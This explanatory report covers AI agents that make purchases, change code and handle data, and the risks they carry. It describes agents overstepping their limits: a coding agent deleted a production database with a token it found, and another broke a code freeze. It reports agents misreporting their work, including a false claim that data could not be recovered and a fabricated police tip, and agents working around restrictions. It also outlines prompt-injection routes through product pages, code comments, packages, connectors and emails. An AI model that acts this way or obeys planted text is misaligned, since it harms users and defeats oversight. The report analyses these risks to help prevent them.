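# AI agents that buy, write code and move data for users: security risks and legal responsibility

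## How does an AI agent act for a user?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to achieve a user's goal. A chatbot can help someone word an email, but an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it, as Ortutay (2026) explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Agents now shop, book travel, change software and move files between accounts, often with the user's own logins and cards. A shop will usually ship goods bought with a valid card number, whether a person or a program entered it.

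### From instruction to action

A language model only produces output, usually text, so it needs other software to charge a card or delete a file. The company that offers the agent usually writes this software, which gives the model a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, with a short description of each. When the model's output contains a tool call, meaning a structured request such as "send this message to this address", the software carries it out. Many tools need a credential, which is a password, key, token or card number that lets its holder act on an account.

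In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to book a refundable flight for under $400. The software passes the instruction to the model together with the list of tools. The model outputs a tool call that searches for fares, and the software runs the search and returns the results to the model as more text. The model then outputs its next call, perhaps one that opens an airline's booking page. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. The user gets a confirmation for one ticket at $380, but learns that it is non-refundable when their plans change a week later.

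The agent kept to the price limit but did not meet the user's other condition. No theft was involved, the card was genuine, and the airline sold the fare on its published terms. The user's conditions make up the agent's scope of authority, which is what the user has allowed it to do, including limits on amount, object and time.

The loop also lets a small error affect later rounds. If the model misreads a fare table in the third round, it may carry out every later step correctly and still book the wrong ticket. Web pages also reach the model as text, alongside the user's instruction, so outsiders can plant text that the model follows as if the user had written it. This is called prompt injection.

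### The parties

Several companies stand between the user's request and its effect, and each controls a different part of the path.

| Party | Who it is | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person for whom the agent acts | The instruction, the credentials, any approval |
| Model developer | The company that trains the language model | How the model tends to read instructions and choose tools |
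| Agent provider | The company that offers the agent as a product | The tools, the approval screens, the records of what the agent did |
| Deployer | A business that puts an agent to work in its own operations or for its customers | Which systems the agent can reach, and who supervises it |
| Platform | The website, shop, code host or cloud service on which the agent acts | Whether agents may enter, and what each account may do |
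| Merchant | The seller | Price, terms, delivery, refunds |
| Card network | Visa, Mastercard, American Express | The rules for card payments and disputes |
| Bank | The institution that issued the user's card | Whether a charge goes through |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and also offers agents that run on them. Meta does too, and its agent Muse runs on its own Muse Spark model (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). A start-up that builds a travel agent on another company's model is only an agent provider. An airline that sells tickets on its own website is both platform and merchant.

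### A card purchase from start to finish

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, is a good worked example because the company described the whole sequence. Suppose the user in the flight case had paid with it.

To book a flight, the user adds a card once and gives the instruction to a "dot", OpenAI's name for its personal agents. OpenAI then controls most of what happens until checkout, since its model picks the fare and its software operates the website. The airline decides whether to let the agent use its site. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that OpenAI has warned that some sites may block agents unintentionally.

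At the checkout, the agent returns control to the user, who reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number, so that neither the agent nor the airline sees the real one. These tokens work with ordinary checkouts, but the merchant's fraud filters may still refuse the order (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). If the order passes, the bank approves or declines the charge.

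After that, the airline is in charge again, because businesses keep control of delivery, returns and customer service. The card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes. A dispute can lead to a chargeback, which reverses the card payment, usually at the merchant's cost.

In the flight case, the review screen is the user's one chance to stop the mistake before paying. It helps only if it shows that the ticket is non-refundable. A user who sees just an airline ticket, a total of $380 and the right card has no reason to object.

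Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from a company that screens online orders for fraud, distinguishes two ways that agents reach a store's checkout. Some use a commerce protocol, an agreed format in which the store hands its checkout to the agent. Others fill in the forms and pay on the store's ordinary pages, as a shopper would. A merchant that supports a protocol has chosen to deal with agents, but one whose ordinary pages an agent uses may not have made that choice and may not know that the customer is a program.

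### A code change that reaches a live system

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, to fix an error in how the shop calculates delivery charges. The shop is the deployer. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them and runs tests, and each step is a tool call. The commands run on the developer's machine or on a rented one, with whatever permissions the shop or the developer has given the agent.

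When the tests pass, the agent uses the developer's credential to send the change to a code host, the platform that stores the shop's software. Many companies configure their systems so that a colleague must read and approve each change before it is automatically released, while others release any change that passes the tests. Once released, the new code runs on a cloud provider's servers and calculates the delivery charge that the next customer pays. The provider will run nearly any code that arrives with a valid key.

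The deployer runs every check in this sequence, either itself or through a supplier whose settings it chooses. A card purchase goes through a bank and a card network, which have their own reasons to look for fraud, but a code change has no comparable outside check. If the shop has also given the agent the password to its customer database, the agent can alter the data directly, and the colleague who reviews code will not see the change.

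Coding agents may also start making purchases. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* describes a plan under which Codex agents could eventually buy computing power or other developer services by themselves, within limits the user sets.

### Approval, and what can be undone

Users and deployers can supervise an agent in three ways. They can approve every action, set limits in advance and let the agent act freely within them, or let it run without approval. Real products mix these. Wallet requires approval for every purchase, but the dot does not need a fingerprint each time it opens a web page. Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps check that Muse does nothing online that the user has not approved. Coding agents commonly ask before running a command and offer a setting to turn these requests off.

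The payment companies want to move from having users approve each purchase towards having them set limits. OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, categories or periods, according to a statement quoted in Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that the product "requires a security check for every purchase", although some press coverage has described Wallet as if users could already delegate purchases entirely.

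Habit may gradually weaken the safeguard of having users approve each purchase. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects most people to approve every purchase at first. He then asked an audience to imagine doing that a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" He seems to have meant this as a forecast (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*).

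Preset limits also have a weakness, because they apply only to what they are set to check. A $400 price cap, for example, allows a $380 ticket whether or not it is refundable.

How much approval an action needs depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A draft email is harmless until the agent sends it, and then no one can reliably recall it. A developer can often restore the previous version of a program within minutes, but this does not bring back customer records that the faulty version deleted, unless a backup exists. No one can take back data that has reached a stranger. Payments fall in between. A merchant can refund a charge and a bank can sometimes reverse one, but somebody bears the cost, and the parties may disagree about who. In the flight case, the user could still get the money back, but that now depends on the airline's goodwill or the outcome of a dispute.

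### What people use in late 2026

Coding agents that run commands and release software are ordinary working tools. Shopping agents have had a bumpier start.

OpenAI's first attempt was Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy products inside a ChatGPT conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that it began in September 2025 with American sellers on the marketplace Etsy, and that more than a million merchants on the shop-building service Shopify were to follow. Buyers confirmed delivery details and paid in the app, while retailers handled fulfilment, returns and customer support, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* cited Shopify's president as saying that only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind by early March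 2026. OpenAI withdrew the feature that month.

Accounts of the reason differ. The Keyword quoted a statement in which OpenAI said the first version lacked the flexibility it wanted. Ortutay and Sweet pointed instead to frequent errors and a 4% fee on each sale, which merchants thought was too high. Both explanations can be true, and neither is evidence of strong demand from shoppers.

In June 2026 Visa announced that it was building its payment network into ChatGPT so that agents could buy from potentially any merchant that takes Visa. Users would set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and decide when it must check with them, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. Axios reported that Visa and OpenAI did not yet know exactly what users would see. The same week Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, told a conference panel that customers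 still could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. He blamed security systems, missing standards and retailers that block agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*).

By July, AI agents were making live purchases in Europe. Visa (2026) announced that agents were buying from independent merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers, with cards from more than 30 issuers, such as Barclays, ING and Revolut. A Visa passkey secured every transaction by tying the payment to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. The announcement does not include the number of purchases, and the chief executive of lastminute.com called the work a pilot and "early days".

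Meta launched Muse, a mass-market agent, for adults in the United States on 8 September. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and within two weeks it ranked at the top of Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. OpenAI launched Wallet in November on a much smaller scale. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but it opened Wallet only to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible American card.

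Muse shifted agents' buying from protocols to stores' ordinary pages. In the week it launched, 15% of the agent orders that Forter recorded went through ordinary pages and the rest through a protocol. By the last week of November, the share going through ordinary pages had risen to 80%, and Muse alone placed 53% of all agent orders. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe had developed a protocol for Instant Checkout that remained in use after that feature ended, and ChatGPT orders placed through it made up 18% of the total. The average agent order that season was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly.

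AI agents still buy very little. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season, but that mostly reflects how few there were in 2025. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is roughly 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. Lack of trust seems to be part of the reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle the transaction. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who try it seem to come back.

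## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking the agent?

An agent can do serious damage during a routine task even when no one attacks it. The clearest cases come from software development, where one command can delete a company's records and the people involved have often published first-hand accounts.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers do not use. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS rented its storage from the cloud provider Railway.

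The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. Crane wrote that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and, instead of reporting it, tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage that works like a disk. To do this, the agent used an API token it found in a file unrelated to the task. The token was a key that let programs send commands to Railway, and PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains. The volume held the live production database that customers depend on. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, and nine seconds later the database and the backups that PocketOS could see were gone.

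Railway describes the same sequence of events. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's systems carried it out as they would a request from any automated script. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly, the deletion was immediate and could not be undone.

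On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild the bookings made since then from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Much of the early coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), therefore described a three-month gap in the data. But on Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data", and Railway confirmed the restoration in an email quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway has an interest in saying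 that all the data was restored, but Crane's message mentioned no remaining gap, so the recovery was probably complete or close to it. In that case, the harm was about three days of disruption and a lot of manual work.

PocketOS was also somewhat lucky that the agent deleted the whole volume, the disk that held the database, and not just the data on it. Railway keeps its own off-site backups in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and the database was recovered from these. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, another customer asked for the same kind of recovery after accidentally deleting the contents of a live database but not the volume. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume. If the agent had only emptied the database,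 PocketOS might still be working from its old copy.

### Where the accounts differ

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave its holder complete control. But Railway's Abdelwahab said the company also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that PocketOS had one that covered the whole account. He conceded that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest option gave too much access.

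They also differ on the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the old deletion route made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway now delays their deletion too. In either case, someone trying to reopen a business that Saturday could not use the backups.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered. Crane quoted Cursor documentation that advertised guardrails that can stop actions "that could alter or destroy production environments". Neither Crane nor Railway explained why those guardrails did not stop this action.

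The agent's "confession" is the most widely quoted evidence and also the weakest. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Live Science pointed out that language models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. An agent questioned by an angry user will tend to produce a contrite and plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what led to the deletion.

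The reply is more useful as evidence about the agent's instructions than about its motives. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. Read literally, that rule does not cover cloud storage. Any employee would have understood that it also applied to a customer database, but PocketOS was relying on the model to infer this.

### Replit and Amazon

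In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software executives' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. The agent ran a database command anyway and erased records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The false report could easily have done more harm than the deletion, since a user who believed it might have started over or overwritten the recoverable copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

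The Replit agent was already connected to the live database, so it did not have to search for a key. The freeze existed only as text in a chat.

Large companies with experienced engineers have had similar trouble. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted an Amazon cloud service for 13 hours the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The service, which customers use to examine their cloud spending, went down in one region in China.

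Amazon disputed this framing and called the event user error, not AI error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon may well be right, and the distinction between user error and AI error could matter a good deal for who pays. It matters less for prevention, because Amazon responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which guards against both.

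### What the deletions have in common

All three agents had more access than their work required. A token meant for web domains could delete a company's storage, an agent building an application could write to its live records, and Kiro worked with an engineer's unusually broad permissions. Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. If the PocketOS token had covered only the staging environment, Railway would have refused the request and the agent's mistaken guess would have done no damage.

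In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the users had also written rules that no software enforced. An instruction to a language model only changes how likely each output is, whereas a permission setting blocks the forbidden action whatever the model outputs. Crane himself wrote that the instructions given to a model "are advisory, not enforcing".

Features that are supposed to enforce a rule can also fail. Crane cited an incident from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands, deleting files and stopping programs. Cursor markets its Plan Mode as limiting the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in how it enforced that limit.

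Another problem is that an agent's irreversible commands can take effect immediately. Railway's website gave people two days to reverse a deletion, but deletions made through its programming interface could not be reversed. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" would not help much, since an agent can type it too. Crane therefore asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the account holder. Railway instead now holds all deleted volumes for 48 hours, whether a person or a program sent the command. This protects the data, but a deleted database may still go offline until someone notices and restores it.

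All of these weaknesses also exist without AI. In January 2017 an engineer at the code host GitLab, tired and working late on a fault, accidentally deleted the company's live database. Several backup methods were not working, and GitLab lost about six hours of data. It is hard to blame the model alone for the PocketOS deletion, because a person with the same token could have done the same.

Agents do seem to make this old kind of accident more likely, though, because they send commands quickly and with less supervision. Abdelwahab also argued that a person knows what "production" means even when the system treats test and live storage alike. He added that someone who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on. He works for a company with a reason to blame the agent, but the PocketOS incident fits his description. A person who had just failed to log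 in to a test system probably wouldn't search unrelated files for a stronger key.

### Unintended actions on real websites

The tendency to push past an obstacle also appears in evidence that does not depend on an aggrieved customer. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a review of its own models' behaviour during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of conduct:

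- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool with which the model fetched web pages

The server belonged to a university, and one of the databases to a state agency that charges for access.

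Most of these behaviours were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude, unable to complete a task as given, "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The published figures are no more precise than "most". *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) noted that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. The review can therefore establish that these behaviours happen, but not how often.

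In the best-known case, in July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. Claude submitted a message saying that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". It hadn't seen anyone, and the page contained no such description.

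This case looks more like the non-refundable flight than like persistence. A list of prohibited actions protects only against the mistakes its author foresaw, and nobody had thought to forbid the model from submitting forms in general. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details and sending anything destructive. The false witness statement therefore broke no explicit rule except, arguably, the vague one about destructive submissions.

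The tip did little harm, because the police site marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The delay in finding it is harder to excuse, since Claude sent the tip on 18 July and the police didn't learn of it from Anthropic until the week of the October report. Anthropic found most of the cases only because it began rereading old transcripts in July, at first to look for more serious incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

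Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all the cases to be minimal and notified the government agencies concerned. It also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked. According to Rijo, the company reported that the new tools blocked every case it had described. This result is encouraging, but it was not a hard test because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

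Anthropic's models were working on test assignments, many of them artificial, and an ordinary user is unlikely to ask for random tasks on random pages. But Anthropic employs specialists to look for this sort of conduct, and they still took months to find it. A small business that uses the same models has no comparable team.

### When a shopping agent misreads or guesses

A bad purchase usually does much less harm than a deleted database, but it is easier to miss. The product arrives, and the user may never learn that a better or cheaper one was on the same page.

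Some errors happen because the agent misreads the request. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen without his approval, using the card stored in his grocery account, for $31.43 including fees and a tip. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked for confirmation first. Operator's mistake was about what it was authorized to do, so better price comparison would not have prevented it.

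Agents can also break limits that the user has stated. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave buyer agents a budget and had them negotiate with seller agents over consumer products. Some buyer agents agreed to prices above their budget, and some paid more than the listed retail price, which was available without negotiating. Ordinary software could prevent the over-budget purchases by comparing the agreed price with the budget before payment.

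Unstated conditions are harder to meet. People rarely mention that a coat must fit, that a hotel should not be two hours from the conference, or that they would pay $20 more for a fare they could cancel. A human assistant fills these gaps from experience or by asking. An agent can also ask, but each question removes some of the convenience people use it for. Users cannot list every condition in advance, and neither could Anthropic's testers.

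### Position, labels and the first offer

Even when the user's request is clear, an agent may choose for reasons that have little to do with the user's interests. Researchers have tested this mainly in artificial markets, where they can change one feature at a time.

Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2025), working mostly at Microsoft, built one such market, described in *Magentic Marketplace*, with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent received a request, such as one for particular dishes at a restaurant with certain amenities. It then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their offers and paid in simulated money. The team scored the results by what the purchases were worth to the customers minus the price paid. It tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and smaller open ones.

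The strongest models came close to the best possible score when the search tool returned the right businesses. They did worse when they had to find those businesses themselves, and a longer list of results did not help. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, GPT-5's score fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 and Claude Sonnet 4's from about 1,800 to 600. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, even when the search returned 100.

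They also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. The team estimated that replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. An agent can therefore meet every condition the user stated and still buy from whoever answered fastest. Sellers may win more orders by spending money on faster replies than on a better product.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied which products agents pick from an ordinary shop page. They built a mock online store and tested agents running on models from several companies, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels between trials, so any consistent difference in what the agents bought must come from the feature that changed.

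All the models favoured products in the top row, but they preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those the store endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings helped, as they do with human shoppers, but how much they helped varied widely between models. If the agent provider switches models, the same request on the same page can therefore lead to a different purchase, and the user may never learn of the switch.

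Some of these biases are harmless. If two kettles are equally good, it hardly matters that the agent picks the one in the top row, and some distrust of paid placement probably helps the user. The biases do harm when position or a store's own label outweighs a real difference in price or quality. People have similar weaknesses, which is why brands pay for shelf space at eye level. But a few widely used models could push a large share of orders in the same direction, because their choices would vary less than those of millions of human shoppers.

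Both studies used simulated purchases and tested models from 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced those, so the exact figures are not reliable estimates for the agents people use now. The study designs are still useful because anyone can run them again on a new model.

### Experiments with real money

Anthropic has run two trials in which an agent's mistakes cost money. In the first, Project Vend (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic staff. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks available online for $15. The business lost money. Some staff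 were trying to provoke the agent, so not all of its errors were spontaneous, but it invented the payment account without being tricked into it.

Project Deal (2026) is closer to what shopping agents do. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated with one another without checking back with them, and made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. The employees handed over the goods afterwards.

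Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model made more deals and got better prices, typically by two or three dollars per item. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice, and rated their deals about as fair as the others did.

The participants were colleagues at an AI company trading second-hand goods, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other markets. The lack of complaints is the more worrying result, because a user who gets a slightly worse deal every time has no specific incident to report, and neither the bank nor the merchant will see anything wrong with the payment.

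### Why nobody can state a rate of harm

No one can calculate a reliable rate of harm per task from press reports, because they provide neither a count of harmful tasks nor a count of all tasks. The PocketOS deletion became news because it was dramatic and the company's founder wrote about it at length. A company that quietly restores a backup, or a shopper who overpays by $3, leaves no public record. The AI Incident Database, which collects published accounts of harm from AI, lists PocketOS as incident 1469, with three reports. The number of incidents in the database rises when agents do more damage, but also when more people use them or journalists take more interest.

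Model developers have better data, since they can search their own records. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* is a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. It reports that in tests for destructive behaviour by coding agents, Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS deletion, acted destructively in 40–48% of cases, compared with 18–25% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The testers had written part of the model's output in advance (a technique called prefill), so these percentages do not describe ordinary work. The notes also report that in Anthropic's monitoring, fewer than 0.01% of completions involved getting around a restriction.

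A completion is a single output of the model, and an agent may produce a hundred of them in one task. If the true figure were at that ceiling and the cases were spread evenly, about one such task in a hundred would include a workaround. If the cases clustered in a few difficult tasks, the share of tasks affected would be far lower. Most workarounds harm nobody, and an agent can cause harm without one, as in the egg order.

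## How can an outsider turn an agent against its user?

Nobody was trying to hurt PocketOS when an agent deleted its database. Someone who does want to cause harm may be able to do so just by putting the right text where an agent will read it, without stealing a password or breaking into a computer. This is called prompt injection.

### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

A language model receives everything as one sequence of text. The agent provider's standing rules usually come first, then the user's request, then whatever the tools return, such as web pages, files and emails. Markers show where each part begins, and model developers train their models to obey the user and to treat tool results as information. This training makes a model less likely to follow an instruction that an outsider has planted in a tool result, but it doesn't rule it out, because nothing inside the model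 checks who wrote a sentence before that sentence can affect the output.

Database programmers once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the databases ran them. They largely solved it by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so that the data could not run as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because a model has to process an email it is summarising in the same way as it processes instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew this comparison in December 2025 and warned that there may never be a complete fix. OpenAI admitted much the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

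A rule to ignore every instruction in outside material would not work well, because users often want the agent to follow some of them. For example, a developer may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on its web page. To tell whether those steps are help or an attack, the model has to infer from the text who wrote them and what the user wanted.

### The confused deputy

The underlying weakness is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, on a machine shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive some of the compiler's output. When one of them entered the name of the billing file, the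 compiler overwrote it.

The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the computer checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate access for them.

Like Hardy's compiler, an AI agent can be tricked into misusing the access it holds, which includes the user's logins, card and files. If a planted instruction causes this, the platform receives a valid credential from the program that normally sends it. Railway also received a valid credential from the usual program when it deleted PocketOS's storage. Almost any text an agent reads could mislead it, whereas Hardy's compiler could be misled only through a file name.

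### What a data leak requires

An outsider can usually steal data through an agent only if the agent can reach private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and has some way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025.

An outsider can use planted instructions to steal a user's data only if the agent can read private data, opens outside material and can send information out. An agent that reads a user's tax records but never opens outside material gives a stranger no place to put an instruction. If it reads both but can't send anything, the planted text may spoil its summary, but the records won't leak. In practice, it is hard to stop an agent from sending anything, because opening a link or loading a picture also sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can contain private data.

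Many useful agents meet all three conditions. For example, a personal assistant that handles email needs to read messages from strangers, look things up in the user's files and send replies. But the three conditions apply only to leaks. An agent that can spend money or delete files can do harm without access to private data if it reads hostile text.

### A product page that changes a purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent for a quiet kettle under $60. One seller has added text for shopping agents to its listing, where a human visitor would not notice it. The agent reads this listing and a dozen others, and its model treats the seller's text as part of the task. The agent picks that seller's kettle at $58, although a quieter one costs $35. The approval screen shows a kettle within the budget, so the user approves it.

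The line between marketing and prompt injection is hard to draw exactly. Ginny Fahs, who directs product research and development at Consumer Reports, cited studies in which claims written to appeal to language models swayed agents, according to the organization's *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*. A false claim that a kettle won an award could also fool a person, but a hidden instruction to choose that kettle works only on a machine.

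The Microsoft-led team that built the simulated market of customer and business agents also tested such tricks, from invented awards to planted instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to businesses that planted instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every technique. These models are from 2024 and 2025, but the gap between them shows how much a shopper's protection can depend on which model the agent provider chooses.

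### Code comments, packages and connectors

A coding agent reads much text that its user did not write. In a typical attack, a developer asks the agent to fix a fault, and the agent opens a file from an outside project to see how it works. A comment in that file, which has no effect when the program runs, contains an instruction to change a setting in the build, the process that turns source code into finished software. The agent makes both this change and the real fix. The tests pass because they check features such as delivery charges, not the build settings.

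A package is a bundle of ready-made code that developers download. Installing one often runs commands on the developer's machine immediately, so a malicious package can do harm without fooling the model. Agents add to this old danger because they choose and install packages themselves. They sometimes name packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for an agent to install it. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) found in *We Have a Package for You!* that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%. Newer models may well do better.

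Several attacks on coding tools have reached real users:

- **Amazon Q, July 2025.** Someone slipped an instruction to wipe files and cloud resources into the public code of Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon then shipped it in an extension with more than 950,000 installations. The company said that a formatting error kept the instruction from working and that no customer lost anything. It withdrew the release and issued a clean one.
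- **Nx, August 2025.** Attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The malicious code searched each machine for passwords and keys, and ran any AI coding agents it found there to help with the search. The security firm Wiz counted 2,180 affected accounts on the code host GitHub. The maintainers switched to a way of publishing that needs no long-lived key.
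- **Cline, February 2026.** The makers of this coding agent had an AI agent sort bug reports, which anyone could file. The researcher Adnan Khan showed publicly that text in a report could open a path to the keys for publishing Cline itself. Cline cancelled keys in response, but one still worked. Eight days after Khan's post, someone published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent. About 4,000 downloads took place in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

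In the Nx case, the attackers already had code running on the machine before they used the agents. The Cline case is closer to Hardy's compiler, because a stranger with no rights over the company's software could write to an agent connected to systems that had those rights.

An outsider can also attack through a connector, an add-on that links an agent to an outside service such as email or a calendar. Many connectors use a common format called the Model Context Protocol. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that a connector for the email service Postmark had begun secretly sending an outsider a copy of every email sent through it. Developers were downloading it about 1,500 times a week. Postmark had not made the connector. Earlier versions did not copy emails this way, so someone who checked one of them when installing it would have found nothing wrong. Connectors also give the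 model a description of what each tool does, and a malicious description can act as a prompt injection.

### An email that sends files out

An office assistant can meet all three conditions for a leak by doing its ordinary job. For example, a stranger sends an employee an email that looks like a routine business message, and the employee never opens it. A week later, the employee asks the assistant to summarise a project. The assistant searches the mailbox and retrieves the stranger's email as relevant. It then follows an instruction in the email, collects material from the employee's files and includes it in a request to an outside server.

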